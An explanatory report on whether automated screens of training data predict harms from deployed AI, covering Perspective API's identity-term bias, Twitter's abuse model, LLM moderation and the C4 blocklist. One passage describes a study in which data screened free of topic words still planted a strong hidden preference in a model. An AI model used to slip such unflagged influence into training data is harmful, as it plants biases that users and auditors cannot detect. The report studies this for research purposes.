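# Whether screening training data for sensitive or biased terms predicts harms in deployed AI systems

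## What a screen of training data flags, and what it would have to predict

Screening training data means using automated checks to find hateful, sexual, demeaning or otherwise sensitive material in the text or images an AI system learns from. Developers screen data before they train a model, auditors screen datasets published by others, and some regulators now ask for the results. Most checks look for words, such as slurs, sexual terms and the names of social groups. Others use a program to score each text for toxicity. Here, a *term screen* is any automated check of this kind, and a *flag* is the mark it puts on a word, sentence or document.

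Developers screen training data partly to clean it, but the larger hope is to get early warning of harms. If flagged text reliably led a system to treat people badly, a developer could count flags before paying for a training run and learn which groups the finished system would insult or pass over. Testing for that link requires some knowledge of how models learn and what screens detect.

### How text becomes behaviour

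A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to make the actual word slightly more probable. This procedure does not distinguish facts from insults. If "she" follows "the nurse said" more often than "he" does in the training text, a model that gives "she" a higher probability makes fewer errors, so training pushes it that way. This is the main reason to suspect that the words in training data predict how a model will behave.

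A language model is first trained on the *pretraining corpus*, the largest body of text it learns from. In *post-training*, developers then show the model examples of good answers and reward the outputs that raters prefer, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training can weaken what the model learned in pretraining or add something new, and a scan of the pretraining corpus does not cover these changes.

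Training corpora drawn from the web are far too big for people to read, so any screening has to be automatic. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion web documents, of which 38.7 billion remained after the first rounds of filtering. A person reading one document a second would need about 8,000 years to read the whole pool.

### Four kinds of screen

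A *blocklist* is a fixed list of words used to flag any text that contains one of them, regardless of context. A blocklist that includes "sex" would flag "The clinic runs free sex education classes on Thursdays." The developers of Olmo 3 applied blocklists to web addresses and dropped any document whose address contained a banned word or part of a word, which removed roughly 1% of the pool.

A count of *identity terms* tallies words that name social groups, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman". "My aunt is Muslim and teaches chemistry" adds one to the tally for "Muslim". The count describes who appears in the corpus and does not mark the sentence as harmful. Such counts can be hard to interpret. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that three quarters of the model's pretraining documents contained gendered pronouns and that only 28% of those contained "she" pronouns, yet the word "female" appeared in a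 larger share of documents than "male". Someone who wanted to forecast how the model would treat women would first have to decide which of the two counts to rely on.

*Co-occurrence* counts measure how often two words appear together. The sentence "The frail old man waited by the door" adds to the count for "old" and "frail". Each word is harmless alone, and the concern is how often they appear together across millions of sentences.

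A *toxicity classifier* is a trained model that scores how rude, hateful or obscene a text is. It can give a high score to "People like you ruin every thread", even though none of those words would be on a blocklist. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers trained one such classifier for each of nine languages. They took texts that people or programs had already labelled, converted each into a list of numbers with an existing language model, and trained a small network to tell toxic from non-toxic.

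A score still needs a cutoff, and the choice is partly convention. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for preparing post-training data, sets two cutoffs. The toolkit passes text that scores below 0.1 on all six of the classifier's dimensions, removes text that scores above 0.5 on any of them, and can send the rest to a language model for a second assessment. The paper recommends raising the lower cutoff to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social-science material, because such writing discusses sensitive matters without being toxic.

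How much toxicity a corpus appears to hold also depends on the cutoff. Apertus's developers removed the top-scoring 5% of documents in each language, a share they fixed in advance. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) instead applied a score threshold to its Hindi corpus, which set aside 498,892 of 83,580,399 documents, or 0.6%. The two shares come from different rules, so the eightfold difference between them doesn't show that the Hindi web is cleaner.

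### What developers do with the flags

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), from Google Research, catalogues analyses of training data by who is in the data, what is in the data, and how the two are associated. The "who" category includes identity terms, pronouns, hateful terms and dialect, and the "what" category includes topics and offensive speech. The third category combines the two, for instance by computing the toxicity of text that mentions each group.

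Each analysis comes with a short form that lists the task, tools, effort, output and recommended action. For hateful terms, the task is to count them, the tool is a word list, and the output is a distribution of terms and the groups they refer to. The recommended action is "Flag hateful terms". The effort is low for this and the other word-based analyses, but high for dialect, for which Díaz and colleagues know of no comprehensive classifier. So a developer short of time will tend to run word counts, whether or not words are the source of the problem.

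The catalogue lists Perspective API as a suggested tool for detecting offensive speech. It is a public toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that developers use to moderate comments, filter training data and score model outputs. According to an accompanying note, the tool measures toxicity, which is not quite the same as offensive speech. The catalogue also separates analyses based directly on words from those based on a classifier's inferences, because the classifier's biases carry over into the results.

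In C4, a large corpus of web text, the analyses found about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. They produced no figure for nonbinary pronouns, because no reliable method separates the singular "they" from the plural. Words for old age appeared alongside "dementia" and "degeneration". Deleting those passages would make old people even rarer in data that already seldom mentions them. Díaz and colleagues list other options for developers, including collecting more text, testing the finished model for the same bias, and publishing a warning.

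Díaz and colleagues' standard advice for suspicious associations is to consider rebalancing those "that emerge in model evaluations", so the developer has to evaluate the model to learn whether the flag mattered. In the version published in 2024, they describe the effects of changing the data as "an area of needed research" and cite the cost of training large models as one reason for the gap.

Counting sensitive terms in a dataset still leaves much to judgement. In *Dialog Inpainting*, Dai, Chaganty and colleagues (2022), also at Google, turned encyclopedia and web passages into conversations by having a model generate the questions an imagined reader might ask. To check whether these questions contained language that might perpetuate bias, they began by searching for 700 sensitive terms from earlier research. Many of the matches were appropriate, such as the word "transgender" in a question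 generated from a passage on transgender rights in Canada.

So they narrowed the search to cases where a term for a group appeared with a possibly negative adjective and the source passage had not used the term. They used a grid to set which kinds of word to pair, such as religion with violence, or race with occupation. This flagged 0.2–0.5% of the conversations, or about 23,000 to 57,000 of the 11.4 million in the encyclopedia set alone.

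Some of the published examples appear to show real bias. One flagged question asks whether a musician thought African Americans were lazy, although the passage quotes him denying that he is racist. Another attaches a quotation from the Quran to a passage about the emblem of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka. But the scan also flagged a question about the first African American woman to become a doctor, because the grid pairs race with occupation. That conversation does imply that the wrong woman was first, but the scan was not looking for factual errors. Dai and colleagues concluded that it was difficult to establish bias without expert manual review, and they advised users to take care. They then evaluated the search systems they had trained on these conversations by how high the right passage ranked, which measures the systems' usefulness but not their bias.

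### Three questions about a flag

Finding out whether a screen predicts harm means answering three separate questions. The first is *flag accuracy*, or whether the flagged text is what the screen was meant to find. The second is *transfer to the model*, or whether the amount or kind of flagged text predicts how the trained model behaves. The third is *harm in use*, or whether people are worse off because of the system where it is actually used.

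Suppose a screen correctly flags a forum page full of abuse against Muslims. A model trained on the page might write more abuse, but it might also get better at recognising abuse, or post-training might suppress whatever it picked up. A correct flag therefore does not show what the model will do. Even a model that does write nastier sentences about Muslims will not expose anyone to them if its owner uses it only to sort invoices by date. A system can also treat people badly for reasons unrelated to any flagged text.

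### Flag accuracy: a worked example

*Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful documents that the screen flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that it flags. A screen can have good recall and a low false positive rate and still be wrong about most of the documents it flags.

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 1% are harmful. A blocklist flags 60% of the harmful documents and 3% of the harmless ones.

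| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 29,700 | 35,700 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 960,300 | 964,300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 35,700 flagged documents, 6,000 are harmful, a precision of 17%. The screen flags 60% of harmful documents and 3% of harmless ones, but harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so about five in six flags are wrong. Deleting every flagged document would cut the harmful share from 1% to about 0.4%, but it would also remove 29,700 harmless documents. If many of those were flagged for the word "gay", for example, the loss would fall mostly on text about gay people.

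The same list's precision rises to 95% on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless. Toxic examples are rare, so developers often balance the two classes before training a classifier. Apertus's developers did so, and tested their classifiers on a held-out tenth of the same balanced data. A good result on that test leaves the classifiers' precision on the open web unknown.

### Why a perfect list would still predict nothing

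Even if the invented list flagged all 10,000 harmful documents and nothing else, it would not yet tell us anything about the model. All million documents go into one training run and produce one model, so they provide only one observation, a flag rate of 1% paired with that model's behavior. A single observation is consistent with any theory of how flag rates relate to behavior.

Testing whether flags predict a model's behaviour requires cases that vary in both. A researcher could compare models trained on datasets with different flag rates. Another option is to use one corpus and measure, for each of thirty nationalities, the share of mentions that appear in flagged text, then check whether the model treats the nationalities with the highest shares worst. The second design takes far fewer resources because it needs only one model, and the SoUnD catalogue's cross-tabulation of identity terms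 and toxicity would supply the flagged shares. But all thirty results would come from that one model and may not hold for others.

Such a test measures *predictive validity*. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), by Jacobs and Wallach, defines this as the extent to which a measurement predicts other relevant properties not used to produce it. Measurements of height, for example, should help predict weight. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from out-of-sample prediction, the check computer scientists usually run, in which a model predicts the same kind of label on new examples.

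Their best illustration is software that American hospitals used to pick out the patients with the greatest needs. The software forecast each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar forecast costs, because unequal access to care had held down past spending on Black patients. Only 18% of the patients whom one such program selected were Black. A program can therefore forecast costs well and still be a bad guide to sickness. Similarly, a toxicity classifier that agrees with human raters on new comments can predict ratings, but this agreement doesn't show that it can predict how a model trained on those comments will behave. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same definition to language models that act as judges, the role CuratorKIT gives them in borderline cases.

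Training data that passes a screen can still change a model's behaviour. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets designed to instil a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Human annotators and language models screened out anything that appeared related to the target. A keyword check and a reading by GPT-4o both predicted an effect of 0%. After further training on the Reagan set, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite leader in 98.4% of answers, up from 9.4%. For pandas, the figure rose from 13.4% to 30%.

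The keyword check had little chance of predicting harm here, because the screening had removed the words it looks for and a preference for pandas is harmless. Still, the result shows that data can affect a model even when nothing in it is flagged. Forecasting from data is hard even with access to the model's internal activity, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried it. They averaged the activity that the data produced in the model before the extra training, added that average back in while the model answered test questions, and measured how the answers changed. For Reagan, the method forecast 22%, which was in the right direction but far too low. For New York, it forecast a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but training cut the figure to 3.4%.

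### From the model to people

Researchers usually sort the harms of deployed AI systems into two kinds. A *representational harm* demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of a search engine that returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". An *allocative harm* is an unequal distribution of jobs, money, services or other opportunities. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides allocative harms into lost opportunities and economic loss.

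According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), some scholars define representational harm as a type of system behaviour, and others as the effect of that behaviour in the world. Under the first definition, a stereotyped sentence produced in a laboratory test is already a harm, so showing transfer from the training data to the model is enough. Under the second, someone has to encounter the sentence. It seems better to keep behaviour and effect separate here, because counting the behaviour itself as harm would settle the question about harm in use by definition.

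*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that benchmarks rarely cover real-world disparities caused by generated text. It proposes measuring *capability fairness* instead, which means comparing how well a model performs a task for different groups. Such tests are easier to build, and the stated expectation is that gaps in performance will lead to harm later. That may well be right, but it has to be shown before those gaps can be used to predict harm.

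### Forecasts, explanations and causes

It is easy to find a cause in the training data after something has gone wrong. A corpus of billions of documents contains hostile text about nearly every group, so whichever group a model insults, an investigator can find passages to blame. Those passages may be the true cause, but the corpus contains similar ones about groups the model treated well, and nobody identified the passages beforehand. A forecast has to be recorded before the result is known, and it has to be possible for the result to prove it wrong.

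The field has done little forecasting by that standard. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that fairness research "remains largely diagnostic", meaning that researchers measure bias after training and then try to patch it. They note that developers can already forecast a model's overall prediction error from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. They see nothing comparable for bias, and they write that the field lacks studies that quantitatively connect imbalances in data to bias in models "across the full pipeline". One of their open problems is what share of the training images should show women if a developer wants an image generator to show women in a given profession as often as official labour statistics do. Setting the share equal to the target does not work, and no known training method produces the desired result. They are promoting a research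 programme in this position paper, but the example does not depend on that programme.

If flag counts tracked bad treatment across groups and datasets, an auditor could use them to predict harm even if the flagged text did not cause it. But a developer who wants to fix a model by deleting that text needs evidence that it contributes to the harm. Groups that attract abuse online may also be groups that post-training raters are prejudiced against. Flag counts and bad treatment would then rise together, and deleting the text would not remove the harm that comes from the raters.

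A retraining experiment can test whether flagged text makes a model worse by comparing two models that differ only in whether that text was in their training data. Biderman and colleagues note that broad findings can change with the random numbers that start a training run, so a single pair of models may mislead. Even if the experiment shows that flagged text makes a model worse, the effect may not be regular enough from one corpus to the next for an auditor to predict it from a count of flagged terms.

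## Identity words in a dataset of toxic comments

The clearest published case of word counts in training data matching a model's failures involves a toxicity classifier that gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, traced these false alarms to the words in the training comments, then tested this explanation by retraining the classifier on altered data (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017).

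### The count

Dixon and colleagues used a dataset of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave the discussion. The researchers listed 51 identity terms by hand and looked for ones that were more common in toxic comments than in comments overall. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

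Those two percentages don't directly give the number that matters most to a classifier, which is how often a comment containing "gay" is toxic. That takes Bayes' rule and a figure for the toxic share of the whole dataset:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic}) \times P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

So about 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic, or roughly 370 out of 640. The 9.6% in the formula is the toxic share of the held-out test comments. Using it assumes that the training comments had the same share, which is reasonable because both sets come from the same collection. Rounding matters more, because the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 75% if the published 3% and 0.5% are each rounded to one digit.

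A classifier that labels short comments containing "gay" as toxic will therefore be right more often than not on this data. To do better, it would have to learn from context, but the data had only about 270 harmless comments with the word. Vasserman's slides, *Conversation—AI*, also from Jigsaw, show the result in a naively trained model, which gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 out of 1.

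### Measuring the false alarms

Errors like this barely affect an ordinary accuracy test, because only one comment in 200 contains "gay". The original classifier did well on 31,866 held-out comments, with an AUC of 0.960, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment had a 96% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Dixon and colleagues built a second test by putting identity terms into sentence templates, some harmless, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and some hostile, such as "I hate all ___". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if a classifier makes more mistakes on those with "gay" than on those with "Canadian", the word itself must be the cause.

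Counting mistakes requires a cutoff score. For each model, they used the cutoff at which false alarms and missed toxic comments were equally frequent on the ordinary test. They then compared the false positive rate for sentences containing each term *t* with the rate for all the template sentences, and added up the gaps:

$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

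A total of zero would mean the classifier raised false alarms equally often for every term. The total does not show which groups the errors affect, so a classifier that wrongly flagged comments containing "Christian" could score as badly as one that wrongly flagged comments containing "gay".

### Adding harmless text

If the false alarms came from a shortage of harmless sentences with these words, adding more such sentences should reduce the false alarms. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages containing the most affected terms from Wikipedia articles, which they presumed to be harmless. They labelled a sample of 1,000, and 99.5% were harmless. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short.

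A control model received 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles instead. This let the researchers check whether any improvement came from the identity terms or just from the extra Wikipedia text. They trained each version ten times.

| | Original | Random text added | Targeted text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness in false alarms (the sum above) | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Unevenness in missed toxic comments (the same sum for misses) | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
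| AUC, ordinary test | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template test | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

Adding the targeted passages enlarged the training set by less than 4% and cut the unevenness in false alarms by 29%, with almost no drop in performance on the ordinary test. Adding random passages didn't help. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the data helped cause the false alarms, although more than two thirds of the unevenness remained.

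The totals in the first row are probably sums over all ten training runs, because each gap is at most 1 and one model's total for about 50 terms could not reach 74. Google's *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (2018), a programming notebook by the same team, also pools several runs of each version. If the totals do cover ten runs, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points in the original models and 11 points in the treated ones.

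### The count as a forecast

Dixon and colleagues made the count after seeing the classifier fail. A developer could instead make it first and use it to predict which words would cause false alarms. The natural measure is the share of toxic comments that contain a word divided by the share of all comments that contain it. A ratio above 1 means the word is more common in toxic comments than in others.

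The table below gives this ratio for the ten terms that appear in both the published counts and a chart of false positive rates for 50 terms. The number of comments is calculated from the percentages.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Ratio | Comments with the term | Place in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 | 640 | 5 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 | 77 | 1 |
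| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 | 256 | 6 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 | 51 | 4 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2.0 | 26 | 3 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 | 128 | 29 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 | 895 | 34 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 | 767 | 14 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.67 | 38 | 22 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.33 | 38 | 2 |

The last column is useful only if the false positive chart runs from the highest rate to the lowest. Dixon and colleagues don't state the order, but their other charts make this very likely. "Queer" and "bisexual" come first in both the false positive chart and the chart of missed toxic comments, while "Japanese" and "Chinese" come near the end of the first and at the very end of the second. Words that raise toxicity scores cause more false positives and fewer misses than words that lower them, so these positions fit if the first chart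 starts with the most false positives and the second with the fewest misses. All three versions of the classifier share one order, which could come from the original model or from some combination of the three.

The count is a good rough forecast. Of the six terms with a ratio of 2 or more, five are among the chart's first six. A developer who had bought extra harmless text for those six terms would have spent most of the money on the right ones.

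The ratios match the chart's finer ordering much less closely. "Transgender" and "muslim" have the same ratio, yet one is third in the chart and the other twenty-ninth. "Bisexual" has the lowest ratio but comes second. The rank correlation between ratio and chart position is about 0.27 for the ten terms and 0.62 without "bisexual", where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few terms.

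Some of the counts are very small. For example, only about 38 comments contained "bisexual", and about one of those was toxic, so one more toxic comment would have doubled the ratio. But small numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier learned from those same 38 comments, and nearly all of them were harmless. It may have treated "bisexual" like words that occur in similar sentences, such as "gay" and "lesbian", which counting each word separately would not reveal.

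### The same words in other models

Jigsaw's researchers later ran the template test on Perspective itself. By then they had dropped pinned AUC, one of their original measures, which mixes comments about one group with an equally large sample of all comments and computes the AUC of the mixture. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that this measure can overstate or understate bias when some groups' test comments are more often toxic than others'. The templates avoid this problem because every group has the same share of toxic comments, which isn't true of real comments.

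*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed several replacement metrics. The most relevant here is the probability that a harmless comment mentioning a group gets a lower toxicity score than a toxic comment that doesn't mention it. In Perspective's first version, this was 0.43 for "homosexual", so harmless sentences with that word outscored toxic sentences about other groups more often than not. The probability was 0.57 for "gay", 0.67 for "lesbian", 0.93 for "transgender", 0.97 for "bisexual" and 0.99 for "queer", although harmless sentences with either of the last two words still got higher scores than other harmless sentences.

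So "bisexual" now falls roughly where one would expect from the Wikipedia count, but "queer", with a ratio of 5, does not. Perspective's first version may also have been trained on other comments, which would have changed the count. Even so, a developer with only the Wikipedia figures would have made a wrong prediction about a different word in each model.

Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and had people label the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them. Of the comments mentioning gay or lesbian people, 28% were toxic, as were 23% of those mentioning heterosexual people and 21% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 8% of all comments. On Wikipedia, the word "heterosexual" had been less common in toxic comments than in the rest. The Wikipedia comparison used exact words rather than labelled mentions, but the difference suggests that a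 ratio from one site may not apply to another.

One prediction from the Wikipedia data was correct for these comments. Dixon and colleagues had found that the imbalance was worst in short comments, and Perspective's first version was more biased on comments of under 100 characters. The sixth version, for which the developers had added harmless text as in the Wikipedia experiment, improved mainly on those short comments. Bias changed much less across comments of all lengths, and Vasserman summarized the real-data results in slides as "mixed".

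The screening also missed a problem that appeared in the forum comments. "Black" had a ratio of only 1.2 on Wikipedia, and the developers added no harmless text for it. But Black people were among the groups whose harmless mentions Perspective most often scored too high, and the sixth version did no better for them.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify the same Wikipedia comments. They then estimated how each term's false positive rate varied with the share of its mentions that were toxic, controlling for how common the term was and how long its toxic comments were. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions was associated with a 6.3% increase in the false positive rate. The model's negative associations with a group before this training mattered less, with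 an increase of one standard deviation associated with a 3.7% rise.

This supports using the count to forecast average differences between terms, though Steed and colleagues fitted the relationship to known results rather than predicting new ones. When they deleted every comment containing an identity term, the pretrained model's pattern of false alarms across terms hardly changed (the correlation between before and after was 0.93), and the model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. In a version without pretraining, the same deletion left almost none of the original pattern (a correlation of 0.09). The pretrained model had presumably learned the association during pretraining, where a screen of the Wikipedia comments could not have found it.

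### How Google missed it

According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, the Jigsaw team tested Perspective's model before launch and it performed well. The team was still worried about systematic errors in the training data, so it audited the human raters' labels for accuracy. Users nevertheless found that the model flagged non-toxic comments as toxic. A second audit showed that most of the training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic, and that the raters had labelled them correctly.

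A 2017 news report in the AI Incident Database describes a toxicity score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman", while "I am a man" was among the least toxic phrases. That September, a person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that the scores were linked to the abusive comments in which such words tend to appear. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes a later test of 198 phrases in English, French and German, in which wording such as "as a Black person" still raised the score despite the first fixes.

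Google's statement that *most* comments with these terms were toxic goes further than the published Wikipedia counts. Given that 9.6% of all comments in the dataset were toxic, "gay" is the only term in the table above for which the toxic share would be more than half. The share would be about 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black". Google may have been describing a larger training set.

Flag accuracy was high here, but transfer to the model still went wrong. The first audit checked whether toxic labels were on the right comments. Few labels were wrong, so fixing them would not have helped. The team needed to cross-tabulate labels and identity terms, which it could have done before launch with the data it already had.

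### One classifier, three outcomes

These scores don't measure whether anyone was worse off. Dixon and colleagues call a model's uneven performance "unintended bias" and reserve "unfairness" for its effect on people. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that gives a high toxicity score to any comment containing "gay".

A website that automatically deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder for people to write about gay life, because they would naturally use the word "gay". If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, they review and publish comments with "gay" first, and people who did not use the word wait longer. If the moderators review comments in batches and publish each batch all at once, the bias may not affect any commenter.

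All three cases use the same training data and the same classifier, so a developer who had only the word count could not predict whether anyone would be harmed or who it would be.

### Twitter's audit of a deployed model

Twitter's abuse model scored English-language tweets for material that was unpleasant but within the rules. Twitter stopped recommending high-scoring tweets to people who didn't follow the author. It also used the scores to rank replies and to prompt users to reconsider a post, but not to remove tweets. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) reports a Twitter team's search for words that the model wrongly penalised.

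They took tweets that human annotators had labelled, marked those that the model had wrongly treated as abusive, and trained a simple second model to predict these errors from the words in each tweet. Then they read through the 350 words, out of 6,313, that most strongly predicted an error.

Many of the words were identity terms from Jigsaw's list, including "gay", "muslim" and "lesbian". Others included slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, words people use to object to abuse (such as "racist"), names of countries and politicians, and "ass" as an intensifier, which is common in African American English. These would not have been on any list of social groups, so a developer who had counted only identity terms before training would have missed them.

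The way Twitter sampled training tweets helps explain the errors. It drew about 387,000 at random, weighted by views, and 2% of those were abusive. It drew another 128,000 because the existing model had scored them highly or because users seemed likely to report them, and 30% of those were abusive. The second sample provided most of the abusive examples, but it also gave the model too many abusive uses of certain words and too few ordinary ones. Because Twitter used the old model's scores to choose some of the new training data, the old model's mistakes could carry over to the new one.

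Yee and colleagues tried Jigsaw's remedy, adding about 46,000 randomly sampled tweets that contained the affected words. The gap between the best- and worst-treated words narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264 on the measure Borkan and colleagues had used for Perspective. Results improved for some words but worsened for others. The team checked whether properties of the data could explain the difference, including the share of each word's tweets that were abusive and the number of tweets added, but none correlated significantly with the change.

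That result concerns the size of the improvement, not the size of the original bias, and with only 33 keywords the analysis could easily miss a weak relationship. Still, it suggests that such counts are a poor guide to where extra data will help. The audit also did not measure harm in use. Yee and colleagues mention lost views and followers as possible consequences, but they measured only errors in scoring.

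### False alarms without offensive words

Large language models do some of this moderation work, often with only a short instruction and no training on labelled comments. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the common belief that these models overreact to offensive words. The researchers took comments that human annotators had judged harmless from three datasets, including the one Borkan and colleagues collected, now known as Civil Comments. A small language model sorted the comments by whether they contained an insult, slur or swear word. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether each comment was toxic, yes or no.

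| Dataset | Wrongly flagged, with an offensive term | Wrongly flagged, without one | Share of false alarms without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 674 of 1,381 (49%) | 1,589 of 28,619 (5.6%) | 70% |
| SBIC | 2,315 of 6,462 (36%) | 1,686 of 23,457 (7.2%) | 42% |
| IsHate | 3,122 of 4,264 (73%) | 1,080 of 13,605 (7.9%) | 26% |

In Civil Comments, a harmless comment was almost nine times as likely to be flagged if it contained an offensive word. All eleven models that Wang and colleagues compared on that dataset were more likely to flag harmless comments with offensive words. But comments without such words were so much more common that they still made up 70% of GPT-4o's false alarms there, so a blocklist would miss most of the false alarms.

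The share of false positives that contain no offensive terms depends heavily on the dataset and on how the model is asked to judge toxicity. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate toxicity from 1 to 5 and counted ratings of 4 or more as a flag. Comments without offensive terms then made up 52% of false positives in Civil Comments, 32% in SBIC and 15% in IsHate. Their summary, "roughly half of all false positives", fits the Civil Comments figure but is well above the other two.

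Some of the supposed errors are also debatable. Annotators labelled the comment "Silence would suit you better" as harmless, but many moderators would call it toxic, as the model did. If the human labels are too lenient, there are fewer real false alarms among comments without offensive terms than it appears.

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the apparent topic of a comment matters. They introduced each of 5,000 harmless comments as something said in a discussion, and changed only the topic and the speaker. With a neutral introduction, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 0.98% of the comments. This rose to 1.36% when the speaker was "a Democrat" and 2.14% when it was "a Republican". GPT-4 wrongly flagged 0.60% with the neutral introduction and 0.76% with the Republican one. The effects are small, but the comments were identical, and a screen for slurs or toxic text would not normally flag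 the word "Republican". Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that the models may have learned such associations from uneven coverage of topics in pretraining, or from safety training that penalises some subjects too heavily.

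## The blocklist used to clean the C4 web corpus

A developer can also use flags to decide what to leave out of a model's training data. In 2019, Google researchers building the language model T5 removed from their training data every web page that contained a word from a public list of rude words. Shutterstock, a stock-image company, had written the list to keep such words out of its search suggestions. The cleaned corpus, C4, was used to train T5 and the larger Switch Transformer. Other researchers have since worked out which pages the list removed.

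### A list written for a search box

Shutterstock chose words for *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" In the list's notes, the company calls the answer subjective, says it can only make its best guess, and invites the public to add words. The list covers more than two dozen languages.

This is a reasonable test for a search box, because a user can still type "sex" and search for it if the software doesn't suggest the word. But a model can't learn from a page that its developers deleted from the training data.

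C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered version of the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its developers, who describe the process in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), deleted lines that didn't end in punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, repeated passages, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. About 750 GB of text remained.

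One cleaning rule removes only the lines that contain "Javascript", because they are usually warnings to switch Javascript on, but the blocklist rule removes a whole page if it contains a single listed word. For example, a 3,000-word guide to caring for newborns would be removed if it mentioned a form with a box for the baby's sex.

C4's developers used the blocklist because they considered offensive language, like placeholder text and source code, unlikely to help with tasks such as translation and summarization, and they made no prediction about harm.

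### What the list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, built a second version of C4 using every filtering rule except the blocklist. It has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), while C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist therefore removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 427 for the pages that stayed.

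The rule itself probably explains part of this difference, since a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is on the list and that these words are scattered at random. The chance of losing a page of *n* words is then

$$P(\text{removed}) = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

which is about 4% for 400 words and 33% for 4,000. A rule that looks at the *proportion* of listed words avoids this problem. The developers of ROOTS, a later multilingual corpus, used such a rule for words associated with pornographic spam, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024).

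Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the pages. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care.

Some of the other 69% were in clusters of hate speech, which a list of offensive words ought to catch, but the published analysis doesn't include a total for those clusters. The clusters are also imprecise, since a largely sexual one may include pages on sexual health. If the sample is representative, about 21 million of the 30 million removed pages were outside the largely sexual clusters.

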